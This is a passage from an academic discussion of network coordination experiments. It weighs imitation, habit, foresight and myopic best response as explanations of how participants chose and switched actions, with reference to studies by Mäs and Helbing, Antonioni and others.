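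Imitation of success cannot explain behaviour in this experiment or in that of Mäs and Helbing, because participants never saw their neighbours' payoffs. Neither experiment shows how common such imitation is where people can see how others are doing. In the experiment by My and colleagues, a kind of imitation fitted the behaviour of people on a ring better than best response did, while best response fitted the behaviour of people in a fully mixed group.

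Habit has more consistent support. *Selection Dynamics, Asymptotic Stability, and Adaptive Behavior* (1994) reports an experiment in which a rule with inertia predicted the outcomes better than myopic best response. Cassar found that both best response and inertia helped to explain choices, and habit would produce the large effect of the previous choice in Antonioni's data. A switching cost has the same effect in the model, so these findings are a better reason to use two thresholds, one for adopting and one for dropping, than to use a different kind of rule.

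Foresight is the more serious rival explanation. In Antonioni's game, a person who stays on the efficient action when three of five neighbours play it earns 1 unit less per round than by playing safe. If the whole group plays the efficient action, each person earns 25 per round, compared with 15 if the whole group plays safe. A person who thinks that some neighbours may still be persuaded therefore has good reason to keep playing the efficient action for a few rounds below the threshold. This would explain both the gradual response curve and the high share of efficient choices at the start, when participants had not yet seen anything to respond to.

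Charness, Feri and colleagues (2013) also found that people do not need a long history of play to do well. In experiments with 580 participants, groups of five on random networks often played equilibrium strategies, even when they did not know the whole network.

The clearest evidence against myopia comes from Mäs and Helbing's second network, in which every participant's four neighbours all preferred the other colour. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, nobody matches a neighbour. Under best response, all 20 then switch at once, still match nobody, and keep switching for ever, like the two linked nodes that always revise together. With a bonus of 1, simulated players were still switching back and forth after 150 rounds, even when they made logit errors, but all three groups of people soon stopped and agreed on one colour. With a bonus of 3, the four groups of people also stopped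 much sooner than the simulations, although one later lost its agreement.

A player who follows the myopic rule expects neighbours to repeat their last choice, but after a few rounds of swapping, everyone could see that they would not. People seem to follow the rule while this expectation roughly holds and to abandon it when it plainly fails.

Some of Mäs and Helbing's participants kept choosing their preferred colour for many rounds although it paid less, apparently in the hope that their neighbours would later switch to it. The repeated deviations in Lim and Neary's experiment fit the same explanation. Such attempts make the most sense in small groups, where one stubborn person is a noticeable share of what the others see. None of these groups had more than 30 members, so the experiments do not show how many people would give up earnings to influence others in a network of thousands.
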